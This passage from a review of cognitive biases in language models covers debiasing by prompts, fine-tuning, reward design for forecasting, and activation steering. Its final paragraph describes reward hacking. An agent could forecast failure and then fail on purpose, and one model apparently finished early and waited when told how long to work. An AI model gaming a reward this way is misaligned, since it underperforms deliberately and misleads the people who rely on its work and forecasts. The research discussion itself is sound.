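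In the forecasting study, the two balanced prompts improved the models' Brier scores by 0.008 and 0.009, but neither gain was significant in the main analysis. A simulated conversation between two people who disagreed made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the score by 0.009, but this change was not significant either.

One-sided prompts are riskier. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes its title question as a debiasing prompt. Like Kaddour and colleagues' request to look for bugs, this question hints that the answer is wrong, which can lower a model's confidence in good and bad answers alike. A request for reasons on both sides avoids that hint, and the user can make it without knowing whether the first answer was too high or too low.

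### Listing other factors

Thinking about the rest of a person's life is the most direct remedy for a focusing illusion. It is also the only method in this section with evidence that it reduces the illusion in people, which comes from Wilson and colleagues' small diary studies of football fans.

None of the model studies discussed here applied the method to predictions about a person's life. The closest prompt, which had the model consider whether it had overlooked anything, improved forecasts of events by only 0.005. It didn't specify what the model might have overlooked, whereas the fans had to estimate the hours they would spend on particular activities. A prompt closer to the fans' task would be "Before you predict this person's life satisfaction, estimate how many hours they spend on each activity on an ordinary Tuesday."

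To test this prompt, researchers would have to distinguish its effect from that of a general instruction to be cautious. The earlier made-up example, in which a long commute has a measured effect of 0.30 points of life satisfaction, is useful here.

| Instruction (illustrative numbers) | Predicted effect, commute alone | Predicted effect, full profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| List other activities, if it removes the focusing effect | 0.45 | 0.45 |
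| Be cautious, if it halves every predicted effect | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Both instructions lower the first prediction to 0.45, so a researcher who tested only the commute would find them equally good. The full profile shows that the model told to be cautious halved every prediction, which made its second one too low. General caution would do even more harm with a factor that models already underrate, such as perceived freedom.

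The list could also increase the predicted effect instead of reducing it. A model that goes through a commuter's Tuesday hour by hour might factor in the lost sleep and missed dinners, and the larger prediction might even be correct.

### Starting from base rates

A base rate corrects the inside view because it includes the delays and failures that nobody planned for. In Buehler and colleagues' study, recalling past projects did not remove students' optimism unless they also connected that experience to the current task. The base-rate prompt in the forecasting study also has two steps. The model estimates how often similar events have happened, then adjusts that figure to the case.

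This prompt improved the Brier score by 0.011, one of the larger gains in the study. A more elaborate version that had the model weigh several reference classes improved it by only 0.004.

In principle, a base rate should raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high, so the user doesn't have to know which way a forecast is wrong. But this works only if the base rate is accurate, and in this study the models had to supply it from memory.

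Stating the base rate in the prompt is more reliable. When Cho and Koshiyama included a figure such as "the acceptance rate is 25%", all the models repeated it and the skew disappeared. This shows only that models can copy a number from the prompt. The questions didn't test the harder task of deciding how far a particular applicant differs from the average one.

For agents, supplying the figure is probably the only option, because training data can't contain the track record of a new model in a new harness. The harness could log earlier forecasts and outcomes and add a summary to the prompt.

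### Breaking a question into parts

Splitting a hard question into easier ones lets people use what they know about each part. In 1975, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found that this improved people's estimates, especially on subjects they knew little about.

Breaking a problem into steps works well for models when the prompt supplies all the numbers they need. Jhang gave four models word problems, each with one correct probability that they could calculate from the text. Asking for the arithmetic steps reduced the average error from 5.05 to 0.76 percentage points.

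In real forecasts the model must produce the parts itself, and its errors can multiply. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and three independent pieces of news each multiply the odds by 1.2. The correct forecast is 30%. A model that multiplies by 1.5 each time ends at 46%, although each step looks only slightly too large. This may be why step-by-step updating did so much harm in the forecasting study. Forecasts made with that prompt were on average 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control prompt, and were less accurate.

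The study's other prompts of this kind had small effects in both directions. Bini and colleagues' four-step procedure for calculating expected utility also did not improve results.

When a model gives probabilities for a complete list of possible outcomes, software can rescale them afterward to sum to 100%. Jhang had models give probabilities for three outcomes, exactly one of which had to be true. The average error was 8.67 points when the prompt told the models to make the probabilities sum to 100%, and 7.40 when the prompt left this out and the answers were rescaled afterward. The models did not get significantly better at picking the most likely outcome.

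### Natural frequencies

A natural frequency is a count of cases. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Many people greatly overestimate the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. The problem is easier when stated in counts. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, while 990 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive are ill, or 8.3%.

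In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people are much more likely to correctly solve problems such as estimating the chance that someone with a positive test is ill when they read counts instead of probabilities. Counts require fewer steps of calculation and make the healthy people with positive results hard to overlook.

Models may no longer need this help. Jhang gave models 20 scenarios with these and similar numbers, and even the small Qwen3-8B's direct answers were so close to correct that there was little left to improve. In Jhang's later experiments, however, small models found problems told as stories harder.

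The frequency prompt in the forecasting study worked differently because it contained no data to convert into counts. To estimate in how many of 100 similar cases an event would happen, a model has to consider similar cases, so any gain probably comes from using a reference class.

### Asking for several estimates

Averaging works because random errors partly cancel. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that even the average of two guesses by the same person was more accurate than either guess. The gain was larger when the second guess came three weeks later, presumably because people had partly forgotten the first.

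Suppose each of n estimates has a random error with variance V, and the errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average's error is

V × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging five independent estimates reduces the variance by 80%, but if the correlation between each pair of estimates is 0.9, averaging reduces it by only 8%. When a model writes five estimates in one response, each depends on those before it, so the gain is likely to be small. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all five estimates share.

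Jhang compared a single estimate with a weighted average of five estimates from one response, and the results depended on the model. Averaging lowered the anchoring index for random numbers from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b. Jhang also told models that something had happened and then asked for its probability, so any answer below 100% was an error. Averaging increased this error by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

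A later experiment isolated the weights in the format. Suppose a model estimates 20%, 30% and 40%, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 27% and the plain average is 30%, a difference that comes only from the averaging. But asking for weights may also have changed the estimates themselves. To measure this, Jhang also asked for several estimates without mentioning weights, in separate conversations.

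The table shows average errors in percentage points. Each framing problem had two versions, one describing a group by its success rate and the other describing the same group by its failure rate. The last column is the gap between the answers to the two versions.

| Format of the answer | Error, Bayesian problems | Error, framing problems | Gap between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
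| Arithmetic steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Using the weights in the average instead of ignoring them changed each measure by less than 0.07 points. So almost all the harm came from the request itself, which led the models to write worse estimates for unknown reasons.

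Weighted estimates still had smaller errors than a single estimate on the framing problems, but mostly because of one model, Gemma 4 26B. The other three models tested were Qwen3-8B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models.

Better formatting did not make the answers more accurate either. In an exploratory stage with five models, 16.6% of responses contained fewer than the five requested estimates. Asking for a best estimate first and then five in ascending order cut this to 1.7%. Jhang then tested these two changes in a preregistered experiment, and neither significantly improved accuracy across the four models. In another test, the models answered on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. They appeared to copy less, as the share of responses in which an estimate matched a number from the prompt fell from 31% to 1%, but the average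 error rose by 6.8 points.

### When the user doesn't know which bias is present

Most of these prompts target a particular error, but users rarely know which errors a question is likely to cause. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which the model finds the bias itself. The model checks each sentence of the prompt for bias, names the type, rewrites the prompt and repeats these steps until it finds no more bias. The test used questions about finance, medicine and law with misleading sentences added, such as "Most people think the correct answer is Option B" when B was wrong. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over prompts with one or several misleading sentences.

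| Method | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 61.5% | 32.3% |
| Warning | 72.0% | 43.3% |
| Examples of biased and unbiased answers | 24.5% | 13.8% |
| Model rewrites the prompt once | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Model diagnoses and rewrites repeatedly | 95.0% | 89.8% |

Rewriting worked far better than warnings, but the sentences added in the test always favored the wrong answer, so deleting them could only help. Outside an experiment, the majority's opinion is often good evidence, and deleting it could make the answer worse. It is also unclear what a model should delete when the question is about the focal factor itself, since a prompt about how a raise would affect someone's life has to mention the raise.

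In other comparisons, too, the effect of a debiasing prompt depended on the bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models. Its prompts made answers to opinion questions much less dependent on the order of the options, raising the score on this measure by 40.5 points, but accuracy on judgment tasks such as anchoring and sunk costs fell by 4.4 points. The study calculated both effects by comparing a neutral prompt with a biased one, so the large gain may partly reflect how much the biased prompt lowered the score.

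Small models may not follow such instructions well. Huang and colleagues tried several prompts on the SynAnchors questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Asking the model to set a standard for its answer before answering reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama but did not reduce it in Qwen. Asking for a second, improved answer raised the share in both models, from 34.7% to 38.4% in Llama and from 40% to 48% in Qwen. Revision may work better for other biases. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that guided revision, based on methods that reduce prejudice in people, was among the best ways to reduce stereotypes in models' answers.

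If the user knows which information should not count, hiding it is safer than telling the model to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave a GPT and a Qwen model a tool that let them send a question to a fresh copy of themselves and leave out a person's race and gender. Using the tool removed the bias, but even when told to ignore race and gender, the models used it only 24% and 30% of the time. Software could automatically hide a random number or an earlier score. Hiding doesn't work for a long commute, which should affect the prediction, but less than it does when it is the only factor mentioned.

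## Debiasing by training and by changing internal activity

A debiasing prompt affects only the conversations that contain it, whereas training changes the model itself. How much training can reduce the biases depends partly on where they come from. If post-training creates them, developers may only need better examples. If they come from pretraining, later training has to counteract something the model learned from an enormous amount of text.

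### Where the biases come from

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions that had also had instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from instructions paired with good replies. It tested for errors including the certainty effect and belief bias. The certainty effect is people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Most people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If both chances are four times as large, most people switch to the $3,000, which is now certain, although an 80% chance of $4,000 is still worth more on average ($3,200). Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows.

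The scores below run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, also human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
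| Mistral 7B, instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The pretrained models' low bias scores may reflect confusion, since a model has to be able to do a task to show the bias. Post-training may therefore not create the biases, even though these results seem to show that it does. In a third test, on choosing between products, GPT-3 almost always picked the last one listed. Among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, those that were better at logic also had more belief bias.

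Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning by swapping instruction datasets between models. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on both the dataset developers had used for OLMo and the one they had used for T5. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and scored the trained models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests. Models trained on the same dataset should have similar scores if the biases came from the instruction data, while each model should keep its own pattern across datasets if they came from pretraining.

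Pretraining affected the models' bias patterns more than instruction data did. The patterns of models with the same pretraining were 11% closer together than those of models with different pretraining. The corresponding difference was 4% for models grouped by instruction data and 1% for random groups. Pretraining also mattered more in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

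Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, which is a strong conclusion to draw from an 11% gap. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, which may explain some of the gap. The experiment didn't include training on human feedback, which may have strengthened the certainty effect in GPT-3.5.

The two studies are compatible if pretraining influences which way a model errs and instruction tuning makes the error visible. After instruction tuning, the certainty effect was −0.13 in OLMo and 0.17 in T5, and its direction stayed the same in most versions when the researchers swapped the instruction datasets. But these datasets contained ordinary instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether training aimed at a bias can remove it.

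### Training on paired prompts

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. To use it against a bias, developers need examples of unbiased answers, and the model can often supply these itself. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, did this with GPT-3.5:

1. They asked the model a multiple-choice question and saved its reasoning and answer.
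2. They added a sentence to the question in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option.
3. They trained the model to give the saved answer to the altered question.

This training doesn't require knowing the right answer, because the model only learns to answer as it would have without the suggestion. The suggested option is chosen at random because, if it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

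As a control, they trained another copy of GPT-3.5 on its own answers to unaltered questions. They then tested both copies on new questions with the bias used in training and eight other biases. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favored it. For the "Are you sure?" and answer-order biases, it shows how often the model changed its choice.

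| What the prompt adds or changes | Before training | Control | Paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| A black square that marked right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| A wrong answer for the model to explain | 33 | 32 | 25 |
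| Examples of bets with misleading outcomes | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| A different order of answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training nearly eliminated the bias it targeted and reduced the others by an average of 37%. The control also reduced the others by 12%, so the paired prompts account for only part of that reduction. Training on the paired prompts had no effect on order bias, possibly because prompts that show this bias contain no extra text for the model to learn to ignore. Framing may also be hard to reduce this way, since a frame replaces words instead of adding them.

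GPT-3.5 is old, but the method also works on a newer model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, in Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. They also tried training the model's activations instead of its answers. The model learns to produce the same activations for the text shared by the prompts with and without the user's suggested answer.

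A preliminary test suggested why this might work. When Irpan and colleagues copied activations from the plain prompt into a run on the altered one, the small model Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying them at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%. Training on answers and training on activations reduced sycophancy about equally well, and training on answers did not lower general-knowledge test scores. However, by their description, the user's suggestion was always wrong in both training and testing, so some of the improvement could come from models learning to reject suggestions even when they are correct.

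### Training on what the evidence supports

Training on correct answers can teach a model less about uncertainty than training on the best guess from the available evidence. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights to a simulated traveler. The model isn't told how much the traveler cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. After each of five rounds, it receives the traveler's preferred flight, so it can gradually infer these preferences.

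One copy of Gemma 2 9B learned from the traveler's true choices, and another learned from the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule to the rounds so far. On new travelers, the second copy agreed with the program 84% of the time and the first copy 69%, while the original model was near the 33% expected from guessing. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either copy. The comparison favors the second copy because it measures agreement with the program that copy learned from. But the second copy's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the option the program ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the first copy.

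The true choices are probably worse training data because early in a trial they reflect preferences that nobody could have inferred yet. A model trained on them learns to be sure of things the evidence doesn't show. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) reports that skills learned through Bayesian teaching carry over to new domains, which is more encouraging than the partial transfer in GPT-3.5.

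### Rewarding honest probabilities

For most real events no program can calculate the right probability, so developers train forecasters on what happened. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to give answers like the ones with high rewards. The reward for a forecast is usually the negative of its Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the average score is

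p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is 0 only if q equals p. A forecaster therefore gets the best average score by stating the true chance, or its honest estimate of that chance. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

Other rewards that look reasonable don't have it. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening.

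| Stated forecast | Average Brier score | Average absolute error | Chance that the favored side is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 70% |

The Brier score is best at 70%. The absolute error, which doesn't square the difference, is best at 100%, so it rewards overconfidence. A reward for favoring the right side is the same for all four forecasts, so it doesn't discourage overconfidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained with a right-or-wrong reward will be overconfident. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that adding the Brier score to such a reward improved accuracy and calibration.

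### Training forecasters on outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on Polymarket questions, with news headlines from before each forecast date. The questions appeared in chronological order, and only once each, because repeats would have let the model memorize the outcomes. The test consisted of 1,265 later questions. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the calibration error.

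| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The improvement of 0.025 is larger than the gain from any prompt in Schoenegger and colleagues' study (0.014 at most), though the questions and models were different. Combining seven forecasts and adding 100,000 machine-generated questions also contributed to the improvement. A model trained with the same method on only the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199.

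A proper scoring rule can still produce overconfidence if the training method distorts it. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model's two sampled forecasts are 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.19. The 90% forecast therefore scores better on average, because 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so training pushes toward the 100% forecast, which scores better nine times out of ten.

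Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers contained gibberish.

Chance outcomes can also mislead training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a die will land on six. The right forecast is 1/6, but whenever a six comes up, training gives the highest reward to a forecast of 100%. To measure how much this matters, Levy treated the answers to arithmetic problems as probabilities and trained a small model on simulated yes-or-no outcomes. In one run, the model learned nearly as well as it did from the exact numbers, but in another it learned little more than the answer format.

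Levy therefore trained on Polymarket's current prices instead of outcomes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market prices on such questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows the model learned to imitate the market, so it would also learn the market's errors. On Manifold, for example, prices for people's personal goals were 4.4 points too high, and a model trained on them would make forecasts that are too high as well.

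Training can also continue as events unfold. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents for eight consecutive days with the Brier score as the reward and reported better forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues trained a model by imitation instead of rewards. They recorded a large Qwen model researching and forecasting 1,028 past events, then fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on these records. On 230 later events, the smaller model's Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 and its accuracy from 34.8% to 42.8%. It also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast, up from 1.4, so it may have improved mainly by doing more research.

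These scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. The model did worse before training, and slightly better afterward, than giving every outcome the same probability, which would have scored 0.771. On yes-or-no questions it scored 0.539, still worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.5 on this scale.

None of these results shows that training removed a particular bias. A forecaster that overestimates the probability of events in the news could improve its Brier score by lowering all its forecasts and still react too strongly to each new article. To test for this bias, researchers would have to compare its forecasts with and without extra articles, both before and after training.

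### Subtracting a direction

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, without retraining it. It does this by adding or subtracting a direction, which is a list with one number for each activation at a layer. *CogBias* tried to find directions for four families of bias. Huang and colleagues first measured how strong the biases were without any intervention.

| Family | Test | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
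|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Average shift after a trigger, such as an anchor | −4.3 points | −7.7 points | −2.7 points |
| Information processing | Choice between two texts depends on their order | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social | Correctly says that a question about people can't be answered | 91% | 90% | 83% |
| Response | Picks the first option in an opinion question (chance: 37%) | 79% | 77% | 78% |

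To find a direction, they wrote pairs of prompts with the same task but opposite advice. For the judgment family, one version says that similar past cases are a reliable guide, and the other says they are not. They ran Llama and Qwen on many such pairs, recorded the activations at the last word fragment of each prompt, and calculated

v = average activations with biased advice − average activations with debiasing advice

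They then subtracted this direction as the model wrote, with a strength α:

new activations = old activations − α × v

The advice for the judgment family defines bias in a questionable way. The outside view relies on similar past cases, so moving a model away from them could strengthen the planning fallacy.

The directions also may not represent biases. In a first attempt, only the debiasing prompts contained advice, and a simple classifier could tell them from the other prompts almost perfectly, even from activations before the first layer. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier was detecting the presence of advice, so they gave both versions advice of the same form. The classifier still averaged 97.8% and was nearly perfect across most layers for three of the families. By the same reasoning, it may still have been detecting the wording.

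At the most effective settings, steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Huang and colleagues also report that Llama lost almost none of its general ability, but they tested this at a strength of 0.1, while the reductions in Llama's bias came from strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. The next table shows the settings they used to measure ability on 25 benchmarks.

| Family | Model | Strength | Reduction in bias | Change in average ability |
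|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Llama | 0.1 | 6% | +0.1 points |
| Judgment | Qwen | 2.2 | 14% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | Llama | 0.1 | 5% | +0.3 points |
| Information processing | Qwen | 1.8 | 13% | −10.8 points |
| Social | Llama | 0.1 | 9% | −0.9 points |
| Social | Qwen | 0.1 | 14% | −0.3 points |
| Response | Llama | 0.1 | 7% | 0.0 points |
| Response | Qwen | 0.1 | 15% | −1.1 points |

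Small reductions in bias therefore barely lowered accuracy in six of the eight cases. The largest loss came from reducing judgment biases, which include anchoring and framing, in Qwen, whose accuracy on a medical exam fell by 50.5 points. Stronger steering probably damages Llama as well. In an early trial, its accuracy on ten questions, such as naming the capital of France, fell from 100% to 6.7% at a steering strength of 0.5.

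The most serious problem is that random directions worked about as well as the learned ones. At a strength of 1.5, subtracting the judgment direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, compared with 0.111 for a random direction. None of the eight combinations of family and model showed a significant difference between the two. Directions from one family also worked almost as well on the others. Huang and colleagues point to a small, consistent advantage for the learned directions, but most of the reduction seems to come from disturbing the model.

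*One Bias After Another* (2026) also got mixed results when it removed a direction for sycophancy from reward models, which score answers during post-training. In one model, the share of cases where a user's wrong suggestion overturned a correct judgment fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on one benchmark. In another model, tested on a different benchmark, that share rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

More specific edits may work better. Tsvilodub and colleagues located the activations that encode what a model has inferred about the traveler. They copied these activations from the model trained on Bayesian recommendations into the one trained on true choices, which improved the second model's recommendations, though not to the level of the first's. Each new model would probably need its own edits, because the directions in *CogBias* were unrelated between Llama and Qwen, and the connections that carry anchoring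 transferred poorly between versions of the same model.

### How training transfers in people

People can learn a general rule and still apply it best in the area where they practiced it. In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples are more reliable, and found that people then used it on kinds of everyday problems they hadn't practiced. In 1991, Fong and Nisbett trained people with examples from either sports or ability testing. The choice of examples made no difference right after the training, but two weeks later people did better in the area they had practiced.

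The effects of training against specific biases can last longer. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that a single session with a video or a computer game reduced several biases in people, including anchoring, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But they tested only the biases that the training had covered. In 2021, Hans Korteling and colleagues reviewed this research and found hardly any studies of transfer to different situations, so broad transfer is largely untested.

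GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern, with reductions of 86% in the trained bias and 37% in the others. Forgetting is less of a concern for a model, because its weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Later training for another purpose could still undo the gain, but the studies above didn't test for that.

### Focusing errors and agents' own forecasts

None of these training and steering studies measured a focusing illusion or an agent's forecasts of its own work. The test closest to focusing added an irrelevant fact about one option, which draws attention to that option without giving a reason to choose it. Paired prompts reduced the fact's effect on GPT-3.5 from 14 points to 6. *CogBias* touches on a related bias in its advice for the information-processing family, which is about vivid events seeming more likely than they are. But it measured only whether the order of two texts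 changed the model's choice.

Paired prompts would suit a focusing illusion well. In the made-up commuting example, a model predicts an effect of 0.45 points from a full profile and 0.60 after a spelling task about commuting, while the measured effect is 0.30. Researchers could train the model to predict 0.45 in both cases. That would remove the 0.15 points of error due to attention but leave the 0.15 due to mistaken belief, because the training target would be the model's own estimate. Correcting the belief would require data on how satisfied commuters are. Training on some factors and testing on others would show whether the model had learned to resist focusing or only to ignore spelling tasks about commuting.

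Training agents on the outcomes of their forecasts looks practical because those outcomes are known within minutes or hours instead of months. Kaddour and colleagues' recalibration only adjusted the stated probabilities afterward, but training could also teach an agent to tell likely successes from likely failures.

Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts of its own work is difficult because the agent can influence the outcome. An agent that forecasts a 0% chance of success and then fails on purpose gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while one that honestly forecasts 70% and does its best averages 0.21. An agent rewarded for accurate time forecasts could likewise finish early and wait, as GPT-6 Astra appeared to do in some runs when told how long to work. Developers could avoid this by having one copy of the model forecast and another do the work, and training only the first on the forecasting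 reward.
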